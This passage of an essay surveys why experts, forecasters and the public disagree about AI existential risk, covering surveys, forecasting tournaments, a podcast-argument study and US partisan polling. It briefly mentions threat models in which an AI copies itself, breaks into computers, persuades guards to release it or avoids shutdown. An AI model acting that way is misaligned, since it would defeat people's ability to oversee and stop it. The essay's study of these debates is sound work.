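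Rosenberg and Mounk were writing mainly about people who think AI is overrated, which is different from thinking it is safe. Hanson, for example, expects AI to transform the world but sees little chance of extinction. Mounk also answers his opponents' arguments. Some call chatbots "stochastic parrots" because they predict likely words from statistics, and he replies that a system able to do weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it does it. He also cites a specific opponent, a *New Yorker* writer who found AI gross and admitted she had never used ChatGPT.

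Rosenberg was right that AI progress had not stalled, so by Lewis's rule about the bank balance he may ask why so many commentators got it wrong. But his own article contains a more ordinary explanation than grief. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that summer to mixed reviews, and a person who judged the whole field by that one product would have concluded that progress was slowing.

In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens objected to another version of Rosenberg's article. He said the label poisons the well, which means it discredits people before anyone has heard them. He also pointed out that Rosenberg shifts between denialism, the refusal to accept established facts, and denial, an ordinary reaction to discomfort. Showing that the prospect of superhuman AI is uncomfortable therefore doesn't show that a critic has refused to accept any facts.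 Stevens belongs to a centre at the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design against the theory of evolution, but dismissing his point for that reason would also be poisoning the well.

The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of *The AI Con* and one of the accused, replied in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) that the denialism label makes critics look frightened, under-informed or wishful. She rejects the assumption that "AI" is a single, inevitable thing, and wants to talk about the harm that companies do when they build and sell such systems. The diagnosis fits her badly, because someone who couldn't face bad news about AI probably wouldn't write a book full of it. But she also diagnoses her opponents, remarking that AI's cheerleaders "(and some of the doomers)" have a lot of cash, which buys policymakers' attention.

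Calling someone a denier also presupposes that the matter is settled. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but the consensus he has in mind is mostly among AI safety researchers, few of whom would have entered the field if they thought the risk negligible. When sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes the figure and adds that a majority wouldn't matter anyway, since 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. A reader quoted in *Yampolskiy on AI risk skepticism*, a discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that he can't appeal to consensus against the deniers and then reject it when it favours them.

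The denial theory also reverses Valentine's. He suspected that people who can't face their own distress come to believe that the world is ending, while Rosenberg suspects that people who can't face the future come to believe that nothing much is happening. Fear might have either effect, so we can't tell just from a person's fear which way it has pushed his judgement. The same problem arises when Yampolskiy lists confirmation bias among the reasons why people underrate AI risk. Confirmation bias would affect worried people just as much, but the bias blind spot makes that easy to miss.

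Researchers could at least test Baum's version. He says that people become more receptive to threatening information when their sense of self-worth has been strengthened. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of sceptical programmers to write about qualities they value in themselves, then show the whole group the same evidence of danger. If wounded pride is making them reject the evidence, those who wrote about themselves should change their minds more than the others.

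### Have the sceptics read the arguments?

Yampolskiy's third charge is that many commentators know nothing of the literature on AI risk. He thinks that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best of it "and to remain unconvinced". No counterexample could refute this, because one could always reply that a well-read sceptic had read the wrong books or lacked a sharp mind. A theologian could use the same argument against atheists. Still, ignorance is a fairer accusation than greed or fear, because it concerns a person's reasons. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't have considered the idea before rejecting concern about AI risk.

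Field collected the best evidence on this. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. About 10 per cent replied, giving him 111 respondents. He found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship programme in which he ran the study.

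Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms, including "scalable oversight", which covers methods for checking and controlling AI systems that have become more capable than the people in charge of them. For example, a person who can't follow a long piece of AI-written code might have a second system check it for faults. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it.

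Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But only about a quarter of the respondents, 20 to 25 people, knew the term that well, so the 15 per cent is three or four people. If it was three out of 20, the true figure for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent.

Even an exact figure would not show whether the knowledge or the worry came first, because people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety. In a hypothetical group of 200 experts, 70 think we can always turn AI off and 130 don't. If one in ten of the first group and three in ten of the second study scalable oversight, knowledge of the subject will be more common in the second group even if reading about it never changes anybody's mind.

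| | Studied scalable oversight | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Think we can always turn AI off | 7 | 63 |
| Don't think so | 39 | 91 |

Of the 46 people who studied it, 7 (15 per cent) think we can always turn AI off, compared with 63 of the other 154 (41 per cent). These percentages match Field's, even though the reading had no effect on anyone in this example. Both processes probably occurred in his real sample, since a few people must have changed their minds after learning more. As a first step, he could repeat the comparison without the professional safety researchers, who may make up a good part of the familiar group.

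Field also ran a small experiment that avoids the problem. He gave each respondent one of four short texts at random and asked for their opinions before and after. One was a passage by Russell on why AI might escape control, another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast *Situational Awareness*, and a news article that did not discuss AI risk served as a baseline. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect a larger shift if sceptics needed only to hear the arguments, though a five-minute passage is a weak test and only 87 people got beyond this stage. Some respondents gave reasons for resisting. One complained that the text simply extended a line on a graph into the future, and that the same method applied to Moore's law would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

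Sceptics could also accuse worried people of ignorance, since Field found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. But concluding that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works would be the same mistake, because people who expect the danger to come from future systems have less reason to study the details of current ones.

His figures also allow a rough check of Sinclair's point, because people in industry should have more to lose from regulation than academics do. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 in industry and 3.27 among academics, as Sinclair would predict. But people in industry agreed less than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29) and that we can always turn AI off (2.71 against 2.93). This is a weak test, because fewer than 20 people from industry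 took part and many academics also rely on company money. It gives little sign that salaries determine people's views on AI risk.

### Three sceptical arguments without the sceptics

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess sceptics' arguments rather than their motives. The group, mostly philosophers, noticed that sceptics usually make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where it seldom gets careful scrutiny. They took three popular arguments, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and checked the steps. They say explicitly that it doesn't matter who put the arguments forward. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the premises without knowing that.

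The first is the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased software and false information. The formal version is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each of these four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of AI risk caused it and whether it takes anything away from present problems. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew.

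Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. They allow that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data does little to prevent a takeover. Their evidence leaves a gap, because attention to present harms could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without talk of extinction. But their method is a great improvement on the usual exchange, because they ask whether attention was diverted, which anyone can check. Timnit Gebru, by contrast, has called talk of extinction a diversion tactic, which is a claim about what people intend.

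The argument from human frailty is that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or poor regulation. Since we have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, the argument goes, we needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues think the premise about human failings contains an important truth. But several research teams could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender might reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. Then every accident with any technology counts as human frailty, and we learn nothing useful about AI from the premise. We might also have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most, although the argument was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

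According to the checkpoints argument, humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. People can decide not to build it, not to hand it a fully automated economy, not to give it access to weapons, and finally to switch it off. Pinker states only the first of these, "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing, because a system far cleverer than people could copy itself elsewhere, break into other computers or persuade its guards to let it out. They are more hopeful that people could decide not to build it, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn slightly weaken that evidence.

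Their reply on the later checkpoints is less decisive than it sounds, because it assumes a system that already outdoes humans at nearly everything. Many sceptics expect faults to show up in much weaker systems, which people could still switch off. The distraction and frailty arguments are about where attention and money should go, and both could be sound even if the risk were high. So even if all three arguments failed, the more basic doubts about whether AI systems will pursue goals against human resistance would remain.

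### Comparing the evidence

The charge of denial rests on the same sort of evidence as the charge of projection. Rosenberg likened public opinion to a stage of grief, much as Pinker likened imaginary robots to domineering men, and neither examined any particular person who held the views they were explaining.

Financial interest is stronger evidence of bias in Leading the Future's donors than in the executives who warn about AI. Lighter regulation would clearly benefit Andreessen's investments, whereas a warning from Amodei could help or hurt Anthropic. But most sceptics are not investors. Pinker and Mitchell are academics, and Bender wants stricter regulation of AI companies. They have as little to gain from reassuring the public as Wiener had from his warnings.

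The charge of ignorance has the best evidence of any diagnosis on either side, because Field questioned the experts themselves and ran an experiment. Hanson judged his guests' partiality and their opinions from the same dozen conversations, and Valentine had no evidence of the childhood distress he suspected. Field's experiment gave the charge little support, but it can be repeated with longer readings and more people. Anyone who believes that a sceptic hasn't read the arguments can also send him some.

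## Experts and forecasters: attempts to find out why they disagree

Several diagnoses in earlier sections rest on the assumption that people who build or study AI fear it more than other people do. Whether that is true depends on the comparison group.

### Are technologists more worried than other people?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares AI researchers' estimates of the risk with polls of other groups. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates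 agreed with it in 2024. The answers aren't strictly comparable, because a person can put the chance at 5 per cent and still call reducing it a priority, but nothing in them indicates that the worry is limited to people in the industry.

The Pew Research Center's April 2025 survey found American AI experts far more hopeful than the public about what AI would do for the country, though that is a different question from whether AI might cause human extinction.

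The public's estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Changing the wording could therefore probably make technologists seem either more or less frightened than the public.

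There is a much clearer gap between AI experts and people whose skill is prediction. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters" estimated threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's follow-up report of 2024, give these medians for AI:

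| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the forecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. Even so, when the organisers asked how to divide an additional $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

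### Who becomes an expert

One explanation for the gap is that the experts know more about AI. Another is selection, since people may enter a field because they already think it is very important. Selection could make the people in a field look alarmed, or calm, even if they learned nothing from working in it.

Suppose 1,000 computer science students have already made up their minds about AI when they choose their careers:

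| What they believe | Students | Go into building AI | Go into AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be momentous and dangerous | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| AI will be momentous and safe | 300 | 60 | 3 |
| AI will not be momentous | 600 | 30 | 2 |

Ten per cent of the students and ten per cent of the people who build AI are worried, compared with 80 per cent of the safety researchers. But 70 per cent of the builders think AI is momentous, compared with 40 per cent of the students. A journalist who polled the safety researchers would report that experts are alarmed, while one who polled the builders would report that experts are mostly calm. Both would be right about the people they polled but would have learned nothing about AI.

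Kestin and Soares say surveys of AI researchers may understate the danger because of the second kind of selection, since people who think a technology might kill everyone may decline to work on it. The first kind probably affected the tournament. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

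Selection doesn't discredit the people selected. A student may go into AI safety because she examined the argument and found it good. But she may also have been worried before she knew much about the subject, as may be true of Field's respondents. To find out which came first, researchers would have to question students before they specialise and again some years later.

### Four months of argument

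The tournament's organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. Participants worked in teams, read one another's reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. After four months neither group had changed its views much, which led Robin Hanson to record his own conversations.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so about distant events because they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long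 run.

Neither finding is strong evidence of bias. A person who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not that person is biased. The second finding could come from a shared habit. Suppose everyone assumes that other people think roughly as they do, and the typical estimate is 1 per cent. Someone who believes 20 per cent will overestimate the others by about 19 points, whereas someone who believes 0.1 per cent will underestimate them by less than one point. The worried forecaster will look like a much worse judge of other people, although both reasoned the same way.

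The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, though the typical view is easier to guess for people who are close to it. It also reports that people who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. That looks like temperament, since nuclear war and rogue AI have little in common, but it may also come from a general opinion about how easily civilisation breaks, and such an opinion can be correct.

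### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

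| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were wrong too, but they were closer: their median date for the gold medal was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2035. The experts' view made each of the four results between two and four times as probable as the superforecasters' view did. Those likelihood ratios multiply to about 65, but the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is much weaker than that, because the results are not independent. Like the ten researchers who shared funders and friends, they have a common influence, which is the unexpected success of large language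 models.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all the questions that have resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, but were closer to the truth only on AI. This pattern would appear if people chose a field because they expected a lot from it, but two fields are too few to establish the pattern.

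The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The participants with the best short-term records did not agree about extinction, so others could not simply defer to them. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which gives them a reason to worry more, but by their own estimates only a limited one. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, or 1 per cent if human-level AI arrives by 2070. A superforecaster who now expects AI much sooner could therefore raise her estimate about fourfold, to 1 per cent, without contradicting herself, and still be at a third of the experts' 3 per cent. The rest of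 the gap must come from different expectations about what such systems will do.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments because they had 59 questions to think about. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and one subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute.

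The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasoning well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved many of the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

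After all this, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

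The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion. A future in which AI rules over several billion comfortable humans would not count. One participant lowered his estimate partly because he came to think such a takeover was more likely than a collapse. Still, the definition explains only some of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 32 per cent for the worried and 1 per cent for the sceptics.

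Ignorance of the other side's arguments explains even less of the disagreement. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to state the other's best arguments, and the answers closely matched the arguments the other side had given. Field's survey had suggested that sceptics may not know the research, but the sceptics in this study barely changed their minds after two full working weeks, much of that time spent on their opponents' case.

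The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that ought to change their minds. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried person who starts at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of some piece of good news, after which she would go down to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't come she would go up to 29.7. The figures have to balance:

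0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

A person's current estimate of a probability must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If it didn't, she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. This limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that she will become much more worried. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that she will one day put it at 1 per cent.

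One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worried person and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The other questions mostly mattered to only one side. The worried participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to new lethal technologies or to actual cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a kind of demonstration that nobody had seen in 2023, though it was not the event in METR's crux. The institute could now check the sceptics' commitment by asking the same 11 people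 whether the break-in, or anything else since, has changed their estimates.

The two groups' views of the longer future were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups differed mainly about timing. Asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

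Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to starting points that have little to do with AI. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everybody is hard, while the worried began from the arrival of humans, a cleverer species, on continents whose large mammals soon died out. Choosing the right comparison is again the reference class problem.

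Someone who suspects group loyalty could point to the finding that, for both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants might follow their peers to belong. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible if they trust the peer's reasoning. Researchers could test these explanations by showing participants the evidence itself and seeing whether the peer's opinion still made any difference.

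### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used podcast recordings instead of an adversarial collaboration, which needs months of people's time. They took 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and had language models extract what each guest concluded about AI and why. The podcast is a series of long interviews that began in 2018, and its guests have included many of the leading figures on both sides. Two models worked separately on every task, and a third compared their results with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each with a chain of premises behind it.

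The models sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. Speakers often leave out premises they think obvious, so the models added the premises each argument needed for its conclusion to follow. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

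There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on extinction. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and leaving out pairs from the same person, gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified a pair as a real disagreement only if one person could not hold both conclusions. They classified 7,526 pairs, or 82 per cent, as real disagreements, then identified the premises at which the two chains diverged. A difference counted as a root if it did not depend on another difference.

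Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether its failures can be repaired. LeCun thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and that good AI systems can be used against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems that rewrite themselves can't be kept safe for ever, and that there is no second chance after an extinction.

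The other pairs mostly followed the same pattern:

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in both arguments | Share of the root differences |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The middle column shows the shares expected if people were equally likely to disagree about any premise. Causes and forecasts account for two-thirds of the root differences, far more than expected, while values account for less than expected. All the pairs behind these percentages are drawn from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and the gaps between the actual and expected shares remained.

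The method does not seem to miss differences over values, which made up a third of all the differences in the guests' arguments about AI companions. For example, one guest reported that a chatbot made lonely users feel better, and her opponent did not deny it but thought human company preferable. That part of the study was small, and the share of differences over values was not statistically significantly higher than expected. A better reason for caution is that hardly anyone defends extinction, so a debate about it leaves little room for a clash of values. Values would probably matter more in Hanson's dispute with Carlsmith over a peaceful replacement of humans by AI.

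The study found a smaller pattern across all the AI topics, in which guests from industry were less likely than others to reach pessimistic conclusions. This counts somewhat against the theory that companies spread alarm for profit, but it is consistent with both Sinclair's remark about salaries and selection that keeps frightened people out of the industry.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only the reasoning people expressed, which may not be the private reasoning that led them to their opinions, and they make no claim about why anyone argues as they do. If Kunda is right, a motivated person will search for causal claims and forecasts that would persuade a neutral listener, and will offer those on a podcast. The study therefore can't show that the guests' views are free of motives. It could also hide psychological diagnoses among other causal claims. If a guest said that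 men fear AI because they are anxious about losing status, the study's definitions would class this as a causal premise, just like a claim about how AI systems learn.

The study lists the claims that somebody would have to check. It traces the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to only three root claims, and the one between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky to two: whether arguments for AI risk can be tested and whether those arguments contradict themselves. This second disagreement resembles the 2023 split between the sceptics and the worried over theoretical arguments, which Rosenberg and colleagues found by an entirely different method.

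### A lecture at Harvard

People who already know the arguments seem very hard to persuade, but newcomers may be easier. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's research institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience also asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

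The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent to 70. This exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could move only by a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9, and 61 per cent of the audience gave the same answer twice. The starting median was also ten times that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, presumably in large part because people who chose to attend an event about AI killing everyone were not a random sample.

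Prior knowledge made a large difference to how listeners responded to the talk. Beforehand, those familiar with the subject and those unfamiliar with it had given similar estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, three-quarters didn't change their estimates. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

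Kestin and Soares take the change as a sign that listeners were updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a skilful speaker with a bad argument could produce the same result, and Soares was himself the speaker. The study had no control group, which their discussion of its limitations does not mention. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from Soares's reasons, from his manner, and from answering the same questions twice in an evening beside other people who had just heard him.

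Like Cohen and his fellow students, the newcomers may have adopted the first view they happened to hear. If a sceptic had spoken instead, they might have left less worried but just as confident. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning half the ticket-holders to hear Soares and half to hear a sceptic who is an equally good speaker. Each group would then hear the other speaker, and the organiser would ask everyone for their views again a month later.

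## How concern about AI has divided by party in the United States

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent, and in most polls since then Democrats have been more worried than Republicans.

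A reversal like this could also suggest that concern about AI is political signalling, meaning that people say they fear AI, or that they don't, mainly to show which side they are on. David Sacks came close to this view when he suggested that the call for a slowdown might be an election-season trick. Testing it first requires separating some questions that news reports often treat as one.

### The polling record

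Feeling uneasy about AI in daily life is different from believing that it could kill everyone, and both are different from wanting the government to slow it down. Pew has asked about unease since 2021.

YouGov polled 1,001 voters about extinction in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four supporters of each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) gives the exact figures. UMass asked a similar question in an April 2025 poll. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, grouped by how they had voted in 2024.

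The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a September 2026 survey on the pace of AI by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. YouGov asked much the same question in two earlier polls, one in May (YouGov, 2026) and one around the start of June (YouGov, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 1,320 adults thought that summer about the government's record on regulation.

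| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unease** | | | |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, 2021 | 31% | higher |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| **Extinction** | | | |
| AI could threaten human existence | YouGov, July 2023 | 75% | 78% |
| Worried that AI could cause extinction | UMass, April 2025 | 60% | 53% |
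| AI almost certain to destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17% | 17% |
| At least a moderate risk that it will | Politico, September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| **Pace and policy** | | | |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Government has regulated AI too little | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% |
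| Companies should pause AI development | Politico, September 2026 | 58% | 44% |

In the Politico rows, "Democrats" means people who voted for Kamala Harris and "Republicans" means people who voted for Donald Trump.

The party that had been less concerned about AI became the more concerned one, while the national average barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of all US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. Another 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

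Some questions about unease with AI still show almost no party gap. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be highly risky for society. Answers differed much more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57 per cent expected high risk, compared with 44 per cent of those over 65.

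The parties differ more over extinction risk than the most quoted figure suggests. That figure is the 17 per cent of voters on each side who are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. A further 26 per cent of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17 per cent of Trump voters. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk and gets 70 per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters. If the poll reached about 700 of each, chance alone could produce a gap of around five points, so the ten-point gap is probably real. It is not much smaller than the 14-point gap over a pause.

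Republicans were three points more worried than Democrats in the earliest of the three extinction polls, but Democrats were seven points more worried in the second and ten points more worried in the third. The pollsters asked different questions, and people can more easily agree that AI "could" someday threaten humanity than say they are worried about it. Still, a party gap on extinction may be opening where there was none in 2023.

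Polls on the pace of AI are harder to reconcile. In May and June, Democrats were only five to nine points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast. In September the gap was 22 points, and nearly all of the increase came from a change among Republicans. Between the polls, Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected the idea, so Republicans may have followed Trump. But AP-NORC and YouGov recruit respondents differently, and AP-NORC's overall figure was also lower. YouGov could settle the matter by asking its question again.

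### Trust in the people in charge

The parties' views on who should control AI have changed more than their views on how dangerous it is. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government and in companies between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
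|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Democrats lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained some, as one would expect if people were mostly reacting to who was in the White House. This may reflect policy as well as party loyalty. "The US government" meant Biden's officials in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, and Trump's had withdrawn some of the safety rules Biden introduced. A Democrat who wants strict rules therefore has good reason to expect less from Trump's officials. By 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 per cent) than trusted the United States to do so (36 per cent).

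Companies' reputations have also split by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America every year. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that the public had seen big technology companies as progressive for a decade, but had since come to see the AI firms as having moved to the right.

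Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of one point between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings. The company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans took their view of each company from Trump, they should rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats do. Perhaps many of them had not followed the dispute.

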